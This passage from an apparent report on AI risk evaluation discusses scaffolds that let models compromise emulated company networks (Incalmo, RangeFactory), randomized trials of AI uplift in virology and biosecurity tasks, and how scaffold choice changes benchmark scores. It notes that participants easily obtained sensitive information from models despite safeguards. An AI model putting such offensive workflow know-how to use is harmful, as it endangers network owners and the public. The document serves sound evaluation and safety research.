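Hacking also suits this kind of self-improvement because an attacker usually knows at once whether something has worked. In a field where each check takes weeks of laboratory work, 15 rounds of revision would take months, so the 40% figure should not be carried over to fields such as biology.

### Incalmo

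*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) built a great deal of expert knowledge into the workflow. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, created 40 emulated company networks with 22 to 50 machines each. To succeed, a system had to move through several machines and reach at least one critical machine or dataset.

Most earlier hacking agents had the model write low-level commands, read the output and decide what to type next. Incalmo puts a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses from five broad tasks, and specialized programs carry them out. Other parts of the layer keep track of what the system has learned about the network, so the model does not have to search through old output.

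The strongest existing approach the team tested was a simple command-line scaffold whose prompt was written with help from a specialist at a leading AI company. In the main comparison, each system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network and needed only one success.

| Workflow | Model | Networks tested | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompt, model writes the commands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 3 |
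| Full Incalmo layer | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 37 |
| Full Incalmo layer | Ten models, each tested separately | 10 | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Layer without the broad tasks | The same ten models | 10 | 0 |
| Full layer, but a model carries out every task | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3 | 0 |

The layer raised the share of networks where Sonnet 4 succeeded at least once from 7.5% to 92.5%. By contrast, METR's improvements to its agent raised GPT-4's success rate on general tasks by 8 percentage points. With the layer, Sonnet 4 succeeded on all five attempts in 28 of the 40 networks. Successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

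The layer mattered more than the size of the model. Small models using it succeeded in 9 of 10 networks, compared with 2 for larger models that wrote their own commands. When the record-keeping services were hidden but the broad tasks remained, models succeeded in one to five fewer networks. Without the broad tasks, no model succeeded in any network.

An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 only with the expert prompt would have concluded that it could rarely get through such a network. That conclusion would have badly underestimated what anyone with access to Incalmo, whose code the team has published, could do with the model. This is probably the best experimental argument for testing model and workflow together.

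The layer also makes it unclear whose capability the test measured. Without it, models completed only 1% to 30% of the necessary steps, and the layer supplied software that performs those steps. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of that software with agents running on Sonnet 3.5, the system failed in all three networks they tried. It could still succeed when they replaced one program at a time, depending on which one. A skeptic could reasonably say that the experts who wrote the software did the hacking and the model only gave directions.

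The model's directions still seem to have helped. The team also tested Caldera, an established automated tool with a library of more than 1,000 actions and no language model, and it largely failed as well. But Caldera is different software, so this comparison can't isolate the model's contribution. A cleaner test would keep Incalmo's layer and replace the model with a simple script. The difference between the two scores would be the model's uplift for an attacker who already had the layer.

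Wei and colleagues excluded outside knowledge from their experiment for much the same reason. If an expert or another tool supplies part of the answer, it is harder to tell how much the model contributed to the risk. Their approach isolates the model's contribution better but leaves out attackers who have expertise to add. Incalmo shows what those attackers might achieve, but it mixes their contribution with the model's.

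Other researchers could not immediately check the result on the same networks. *AEGIS* (2026), a project on training exercises for cyber defense, reports that Incalmo's benchmark was not public when the project ran its tests. The project instead tried two AI tools with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a network of 46 machines and appliances from a large defense exercise.

### Newer models

Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer ones can make progress through a network of several machines without anything as elaborate as Incalmo. *RangeFactory* (2026) compares four AI agents on 1,148 emulated networks, giving each the same prompt and tools, a limit of 300 turns and one hour per run. When the researchers made the surrounding networks larger, the rate of complete success fell by about 10 percentage points for every agent. All four must therefore have completed at least a tenth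 of the smaller networks. (These are different networks from Incalmo's, so the results are not directly comparable with Sonnet 4's 3 out of 40.)

The models differed substantially when given the same workflow, so the choice of model still matters even when the workflow is good. All four agents also did substantially better when told which services to target and which known flaws those services had. A more limited hint helped only a little. A knowledgeable operator could supply the more useful information, so a test that withholds it will underestimate what the model can do for that person.

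Better models may therefore need less help carrying out each step but still benefit from expert knowledge. If so, the 85-point gain that Incalmo gave Sonnet 4 is a poor guide to what the same layer would add today. Evaluators would have to measure the effect again for each new generation of models.

Searching for good workflows may also be getting easier. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another benchmark of AI systems in realistic networks, cites 2026 work by Liu and colleagues on synthesizing multi-agent harnesses that look for software flaws. If such methods become reliable, the cost that limited Wei and colleagues to about three scaffold designs will matter less.

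### Choosing a workflow to test

Evaluators who test a model and workflow together must decide how much expertise to write into the workflow. For a project like VoidLink, they could use harmless software of similar size. They could give an agent a complete specification, have it work sprint by sprint, and count how many features pass their acceptance tests. They could then give the same agent only a short description of the finished product, with the same token budget, and apply the same tests. This would provide the comparison that the VoidLink case lacks.

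Someone still has to provide the specification. If the evaluators write it, the score depends partly on how well they know the field. If the model writes it, as it largely did for VoidLink, the score depends on how well somebody directs the model and notices its mistakes. Evaluators could get a repeatable result for the system by keeping all of this constant across tests, but they still would not know how many people outside the laboratory could get the same result.

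## The case for testing what people achieve

Researchers can learn how many people could get the same result only by giving people the AI and seeing how they do. Supporters of this approach point out that a model's test score, unlike uplift, involves no comparison with working without AI. A model might answer every question about a laboratory method correctly and still add nothing, because a search engine would have found the same answers. It might also be able to provide all the information an amateur needs and still not help, because the amateur asks the wrong questions or can't tell good answers from bad ones.

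Testing people also removes some guesswork. Anyone who tests a model, with or without a workflow, has to assume how skilled an attacker is and how they would go about the job. In a trial, participants bring their own skills and choose their own approach. If they resemble the attackers of concern, the result needs much less interpretation than a benchmark score.

### How an uplift trial works

A person can learn a job from scratch only once, so researchers can't watch the same person learn it both with and without AI. Instead, they compare groups. In a *randomized controlled trial*, researchers choose at random who gets the AI, which tends to balance the groups in talent, patience, experience and anything else that nobody thought to measure. If the groups' results differ, the cause is either the AI or luck, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck could easily produce.

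Researchers call the groups *arms*, and estimate uplift by subtraction:

Average uplift = success rate in the AI arm − success rate in the control arm

The control arm stands in for Y(no model, w₀, h), so its members need the tools they would use if they had no AI. If they had no internet, the measured uplift would include everything a search engine can find. The researchers must also keep AI out of the control arm, which is harder now that search engines put AI summaries above their results.

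*Blinding* means hiding who is in which arm. Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, but the people who grade their work don't need to know. The *primary endpoint* is the outcome researchers name in advance as the basis for their main conclusion. Without one, they could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and pick the best. At the usual 5% standard of significance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked like a success even if the AI had no effect.

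"Access to AI" always means access through some workflow. Participants get a chat window or a coding agent, perhaps some training, and a fixed number of hours, and then work however they choose. Researchers normally count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including people who barely use the AI. Randomization makes the comparison fair, but the trial still measures the effect of having a model available in a particular form, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it well.

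### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm, using public random numbers from times registered in advance so that nobody could repeat the draw to get a preferred result.

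The participants worked alone on five tasks that modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions apart from safety training. They had to work out how to do each task and which materials to request. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core sequence, and finishing all three was the primary endpoint.

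Both arms could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off, and received new models as the companies released them. All participants had four hours of general training in using AI before being randomly assigned to an arm. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet arm, but four of its members later admitted to using them occasionally. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusion.

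Two coordinators who knew the assignments carried samples to the graders in mixed batches, so the graders couldn't tell which arm a sample came from. The researchers lowered the passing mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before anyone on the analysis side knew who had been in which arm.

| Outcome | AI arm | Internet arm | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
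| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The AI arm did slightly worse on the primary endpoint, by 1.4 percentage points, so there was no sign of uplift on that measure. The P value of 0.759 means that, if the AI made no difference, luck alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI arm about 76% of the time.

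The other results look better for the AI. Its users succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was significant when Hong and colleagues included all participants. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the advantage in growing cells was significant. This is weaker evidence because people were assigned to groups before their attendance was known, so the regular attenders in each group may differ in more than their access to AI.

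### Only nine people finished

The main difficulty with the trial is that almost nobody reached its primary endpoint. Nine people did, four in one arm and five in the other. Before the trial began, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would reach it. About 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%.

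So few people succeeded that two more finishers would have put the AI arm ahead. With five finishers in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is a success rate of 17%, about 2.6 times the rate in the internet arm.

*Power* is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that AI doubles the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect this, so nearly two out of three such trials would miss it. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.5%, roughly one trial in four would still miss the effect. Detecting the doubling 80% of the time would take more than 300 people in each arm.

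The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two arms runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The forecasters' predicted ratio of 2.25 (27% to 12%) falls inside this interval. But they were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, since a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 people in the AI arm.

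Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less convincing than a planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right if "large" means a tripling or more, but the trial provides much less evidence about whether AI doubled a novice's chances.

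Luca Righetti of METR, one of the trial's senior authors, thinks it was very informative all the same. People had disagreed widely about how much novices could do without AI, and the trial provided a baseline. If a later trial finds an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, the result will be easier to interpret.

Righetti also explains why such trials are rare. This one took four people more than a year to set up and run, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The hardest thing to find was staff who could run the trial well.

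Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies can run on every model in between. This only works if the release is reversible. A company that serves a model from its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a danger, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its trial would have to come before release.

### Bad advice or unpracticed hands

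The models in the trial did very well on biology tests. According to Righetti, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It is not obvious why a novice with access to such a model would do no better than a novice without one.

The participants sent the AI an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used the AI more weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, the AI users found the AI less helpful than they had in the second week, while the internet users had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

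One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down and is usually learned through practice. A chatbot can describe how to keep a sample sterile, but the novice still has to do it. On this view, better models won't help much, because the novice lacks the necessary manual and visual skills.

In their October 2026 essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too many different skills. They distinguish between muscle memory, expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, and knowledge spread across a team. They also rank skills by how long they take to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Recognizing common failures takes weeks to months, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience.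 In their view, people who call tacit knowledge a barrier are often thinking of diagnosing new failures, although the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. About 131,500 people earned degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2022, so basic laboratory skill can't be very rare.

The trial partly supports this argument. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet arm managed it without a teacher or AI. But assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than the researchers had expected, and very few people completed the whole sequence in 156 hours. Needing several skills in a row can stop most people, even if each skill takes only weeks to learn.

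Another, simpler explanation is that the AI was often wrong. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organization RAND looked into this in more detail. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe how the team went through the participants' conversations with the models and used the trial's records to reconstruct what the participants had done.

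Part of the DNA task required no laboratory work. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable way to join them, which a good model should be able to help with. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The reanalysis used laboratory notebooks to see what each person had tried in their last attempt.

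| People in the AI arm | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and the right method | not recorded separately | 29 |
| Finished the DNA task | 12 | 12 |
| Share of those who could have finished and did | 21% | 41% |

The first version makes the laboratory work look like the main obstacle, since 44 people apparently had what they needed and still failed. In the second version, about half of the 60 had already gone wrong before the laboratory work could have succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41%, but acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other participants would have failed in the laboratory anyway. People who worked out the right pieces may also have been more careful, in which case 41% would be too high for the rest.

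Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. Both findings suggest that a new trial would find more uplift, though how much more is uncertain because better advice removes only one of the obstacles. The trial's result is clearly a poor guide to current models, and it shouldn't be cited as evidence that AI can't help novices in a laboratory, because the models it tested gave wrong answers.

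### Novices at a computer

Novices gain much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, produced the study with SecureBio. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with internet access attempted four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

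The improvement on a typical task in the Active Site laboratory was about 1.4-fold, and the top of its range, 2.62, is just below the bottom of the other study's range. The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But the difference is large, and it fits the Active Site trial's finding that the AI helped people get started and make progress more than it helped them finish.

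A multiple like 4.16 can also make a change sound larger than it is. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives accuracy rates of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the AI users still got most of the problems wrong. The difference is about 12 percentage points, compared with minus 1.4 points in Active Site's result. According to the commentary, the task closest to real misuse also gave the noisiest results.

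Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on their own, and the models often did better than the novices using them. The novices were evidently failing to use the AI well, or overruling it when it was right. Trials with people alone can therefore underestimate the danger of tasks done entirely on a computer, where an attacker can copy the model's answer or leave an agent to do the work. When that happens, the model's own score is a better guide. In a laboratory, somebody has to handle the materials, so the novice's limitations are part of what evaluators need to measure.

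Safeguards did not seem to hinder participants much. About 90% said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information from the models.

### The missing expert trials

Both of these trials recruited novices, which is typical of the field. By mid-2026, the published trials of AI assistance in biology covered the following combinations of operator and setting. Some of the computer-based trials included more than one kind of operator.

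| Operator | Trials on a computer or on paper | Trials in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3 | 2 |
| Some experience | 3 | 0 |
| Expert | 3 | 0 |

In the second laboratory trial, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days on a simple procedure with bacteria. The result was not statistically significant. Nobody had published a trial of whether AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work.

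In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, Anthropic tested whether its Claude Mythos Preview model helped PhD-level biologists write detailed plans for a dangerous biological scenario. Those with the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, while those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable. The results show that people who already know a field can gain a good deal from AI, but they don't measure how much faster or more reliably these biologists would work in a laboratory.

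Experts may also gain more than beginners. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A larger gain for experts would make sense, though, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, someone with training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, whereas a novice may follow bad advice for a week.

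Righetti considers trials with experts essential and wants people to start piloting them now. These trials will be harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are more difficult to recruit and it is easier to check whether a novice has completed a standard procedure than whether a team has made progress on something new. They would also need closer oversight, because experts trying to do something novel and dangerous might succeed.

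### When people refuse to work without AI

Trials with skilled people face a further problem in software, where AI is already part of the job. METR's first trial with experienced open-source developers, using data from early 2025, found that AI made them about 20% slower. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results.

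The trial required developers to do some of their tasks without AI, and an increasing number of them declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The developers and tasks that would have benefited most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low. Becker and colleagues had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

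Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the selection happens before assignment. The same thing could happen in other fields as people get used to working with AI. METR (2026) wrote in July that comparing researchers with and without AI would be ideal, but that getting an accurate estimate this way is very difficult.

METR has since tried to get around the problem by giving everybody AI and randomizing which model they get. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

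This design removes the two main sources of bias in the developer trial. Nobody has to give up AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to stay away, and nobody can hold back tasks, because there is only one. The design also suits decisions about whether to release a model, because if an older model is already public, the AI developer mostly needs to know how much the new one would add.

However, the trial measures the difference between two models, Y(new model, w, h) − Y(old model, w, h), rather than uplift over having no AI. If another trial showed that the older model made the same people 1.5 times as fast as they were with no AI, multiplying the two figures would give an estimated 2.7-fold speed-up for the newer one. Without such a trial, the older model's uplift is unknown. The comparison would also show no difference between two equally dangerous models, however much each helped. To separate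 the people's contribution from the AI's, researchers would need to let each model attempt the job alone and compare its results with the teams' results.

The study was a pilot with a single task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. Speeding up a script is also an unusually convenient task for a trial, because anyone can measure the result at any moment. The 1.8 figure is weak evidence about slower, messier research. The method still looks promising for testing skilled people who would refuse to join a control arm without AI.

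### Novices with chatbots, experts with workflows

The most serious objection to the existing evidence is that it concerns the wrong people using AI in the wrong way. A trial of novices using a chat window gives almost no information about what someone like VoidLink's developer could do.

Hong and colleagues accept much of this. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what would happen once people build more tools and scaffolding around the models. They also suspect that four hours of training was too little for participants to learn to use the AI well. Righetti adds that outsiders may need months after a release to develop the tools that make a model most useful. A trial that started on release day would be over by then.

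Supporters of novice trials can reply that novices far outnumber experts, so a small improvement among them could matter more. Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts attempt something harmful. If AI raises the experts' success rate by 30 percentage points, it adds three successes, whereas raising the novices' rate by one point adds ten. Experts also had a fair chance of success without AI, so a sudden increase in what novices can do would be a bigger change.

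This is a good reason to care about novices, but it makes the existing trials look less adequate. An improvement of one percentage point is far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect, yet on these figures it would matter more than the experts' 30 points. Most novices who could do harm will never try, and the argument also assumes that every success is equally harmful, when an expert might do much more damage than a novice.

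Getting from a trial result to a level of risk therefore takes considerable judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They apparently think that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles a novice faces. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw Active Site's results and each other's forecasts, so even an imprecise trial can narrow a disagreement.

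Novices and experts are also less separate than the objection implies. The partial replication of VoidLink suggests that an expert who packages a good workflow could pass on some of their expertise to people who would never have worked it out alone. Their uplift might be closer to the expert's than to anything Active Site measured. A trial could test this by giving some novices a chat window and others a ready-made workflow with the same model, although it would need more participants than a two-arm trial.

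## How much the workflow changes a fixed model's results

Testing a model and workflow together is worthwhile only if the workflow greatly changes what a fixed model achieves. The two measurements so far differ widely. METR's agent software added 8 percentage points for GPT-4 on general tasks, while Incalmo's layer added 85 for Claude Sonnet 4 on emulated networks. During 2026, many more researchers compared scaffolds on the same model, nearly always on coding or general office work. These researchers disagree about how large the effect is and whether it shrinks as models improve. The case for testing the model in one good scaffold, with a moderate safety margin, depends on the effect being small.

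Several studies found differences large enough to change a verdict on a model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured a 28-point gap between scaffolds for one model on research questions for a general assistant. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), the weakest of three models fixed 39% of a set of software bugs in one scaffold and 63% in another. In *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 completed 57% of a set of hard command-line tasks in one scaffold and 30% in another. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found gains of 7 to 9 points when two strong models moved from a minimal scaffold to a full product.

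Other teams found that the scaffold had very little effect on results. Liu and Han (2026) concluded in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that changing the scaffold mostly changes how many tokens a model uses. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found small average differences on private coding tasks, and *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) found the same on everyday errands such as choosing a restaurant. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reached similar conclusions, as did METR when it compared its own scaffolds with two commercial ones.

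| Study | Models | Tasks | What changed | Difference within a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 5 | 139 research questions | Three ways of organizing the agent | 3 to 28 points |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 63 hard command-line tasks, plus two other sets | Four general scaffolds and two vendors' own | 6 to 27 points on the command-line tasks |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 350 software bugs | Seven general scaffolds | 10 to 24 points |
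| Hu and colleagues | 10 | Software bugs; rebuilding whole programs | Minimal scaffold or full product | Under 1 to about 6 points on bugs for the models with published figures; 7 to 9 on programs for the two strongest |
| Liu and Han | 7 | Up to 492 software bugs, plus two smaller checks | Three production scaffolds | Mostly within 5 points, with exceptions of 8 to 14 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 50 command-line tasks | Three open-source scaffolds | 0 to 8 points |
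| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 | 642 coding tasks | Three scaffolds | 6 to 7.5 points for one model |
| Koc and colleagues | 12 | 100 everyday tasks | Five scaffolds | Typically 6 points |
| Arjmandi | 2 | 80 private coding tasks | Vendor's own scaffold or a neutral one | About 1 point on average |
| METR | 2 | METR's time horizon tasks | Vendor's own scaffold or METR's | No significant difference in time horizon |

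### Differences that cancel out

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over models, which hides differences between scaffolds because a scaffold that suits one model badly may suit another well. Koc and colleagues report that their five scaffolds had average success rates between 42.9% and 45.2%, but a typical model's best and worst scaffolds were 6 points apart, and among the five strongest models the typical gap was 10 points. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in Pi, a lightweight scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code, while Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better in Claude Code than in Pi.

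Li and colleagues found the same pattern, although theirs is one of the studies with large effects. On the hard command-line tasks, their four general scaffolds averaged between 28% and 35% across the five models, a spread of about 7 points. Claude Opus 5's scores alone had a spread of 27 points. Switching from OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, to Pi lowered Claude's score by 27 points and raised GPT-6 Astra's by 11, which reversed the order of the two models' scores.

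Averaging over tasks can hide large differences between scaffolds. Arjmandi compared Anthropic's own scaffold with a neutral one on Claude Opus 4.8 and found an overall difference of 1.25 points, well within the range of chance. But with Anthropic's scaffold, the model did 9 points worse on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 24 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the data, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the split.

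Some studies report the share of variation that each factor explains, which can be even more misleading. In *ShellBench*, the model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores and the scaffold 0.36%. The models' pass rates ranged from 19% to 62%, so the model was bound to explain most of the variation. Among the five strongest models, the scaffold's share rose to 16.5%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeds, but most of the variation comes from differences between tasks and from luck, and even the choice of model explains only 2.7%.

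An average over models is the wrong figure for a test of dangerous capability, because the elicitation gap depends on the best workflow for the model under test. Testing with a scaffold that makes no difference on average could still understate that model's capability by 10 or 20 points.

### How much is luck

Searching for the best workflow creates a different error, because the highest of several scores is often partly luck. Liu and Han measured how large this error can be by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. On 45 difficult bugs, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Most of these changes canceled out in the total score, but they make real differences hard to detect in a small test. With 45 tasks, the study would have detected a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

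A larger set of 445 bugs let Liu and Han rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. A single run could still be misleading. With one DeepSeek model, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In a second run, one scored 3.4 points lower than another, which would have been statistically significant on its own. When they combined the two runs, no difference was significant.

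Many of the other studies ran each combination only once or twice. The 27-point gap for Claude Opus 5 comes from one scored run of 63 tasks in each scaffold, with 36 successes in one and 19 in the other. If the two runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 10 to 44 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But this was the largest of many gaps in the study, so the true gap is probably smaller.

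### Faults that look like missing ability

One of the largest reported gains came mostly from changing how the scaffold connected to the benchmark, rather than from better scaffold design. Zheng and colleagues ran the model GLM 5.1 in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, with two different connections. The bare connection required the model to write its code changes as a patch in an exact format. The model solved 19.3% of the bugs, and the benchmark could not apply 69% of the patches. The full connection let the model edit the files directly and had the benchmark's software collect the changes. With it, the model solved 71.2% of the bugs.

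That is a gain of 52 points from removing an obstacle that was irrelevant to whether the model could fix bugs.

A weak baseline can also inflate the gap between properly connected scaffolds. In the main comparison, the GenericAgent scaffold came last with all three models. The table below shows the gap between the best and worst scaffolds with and without GenericAgent and its automatically evolved variant.

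| Model | All seven scaffolds | Without GenericAgent and its variant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 24 points | 10 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 10 points | 4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 points | 6 points |

More than half of the largest gap therefore came from one poor performer and its offshoot. (GenericAgent was also the cheapest scaffold with every model, so it may have been giving up success to save tokens.)

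Li and colleagues read the records of their runs to find out why the same model did much better in some scaffolds than in others. In 180 of the 192 responses to errors that the team examined, the model tried to fix its mistake without prompting. Success often depended on whether the scaffold returned the error in a form the model could use. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. That rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 kept omitting a required part of an editing command. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

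A competent tester could fix most of these problems in an afternoon. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, they would count as spurious failures. Most of these studies run each scaffold unmodified, so they tend to overstate how much the scaffold still matters after careful elicitation.

When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, it looked for tasks where the commercial scaffolds did much worse and checked those runs for technical faults. In some cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also added messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left. METR then resampled the results to allow for chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%, which is still not a significant difference.

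Liu and Han traced one of their few large differences to a similar fault. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the open-source scaffold OpenCode had a bug-solving rate 8 to 9 points lower than either competitor's. When a response hit the length limit, OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. This ended 34 runs, and all but one failed. On the 73 tasks where an OpenCode run had ended this way, a higher limit raised successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The improvement narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits the explanation.

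An earlier example comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. Claude Opus 4.5, then among the strongest models, nearly doubled its score with a different scaffold. This single comparison suggests that the original setup held the model back, but it doesn't measure how much good scaffolds differ from each other.

Some real differences probably remain after testers remove the faults. Claude Opus 5's results in OpenHands and Pi differed by 17 tasks, and it is unclear how many of those a time limit on commands would have recovered. Testers also have to find the faults, and one that affects one model may not affect another, so a scaffold that worked well last year can fail unnoticed with a new model.

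### The GAIA experiment

Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. GAIA questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each.

Five models were tested in three scaffolds. In the first, the model acted, read the result and acted again in a loop. In the second, it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor that did each part and a rater that reviewed progress. The table shows the gap between each model's results in its best and worst scaffolds.

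| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. The three Claude models fit that prediction on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap, answering 84% correctly in its best scaffold and 56% in the simple loop.

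The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. Counting them as wrong unfairly lowers the scores of the two planning scaffolds, where most of the faults occurred. But leaving them out may inflate those scores, because the fault arose when the model fetched web pages, and questions that need many pages may be harder than the rest. The true gap could be between 14 and 28 points.

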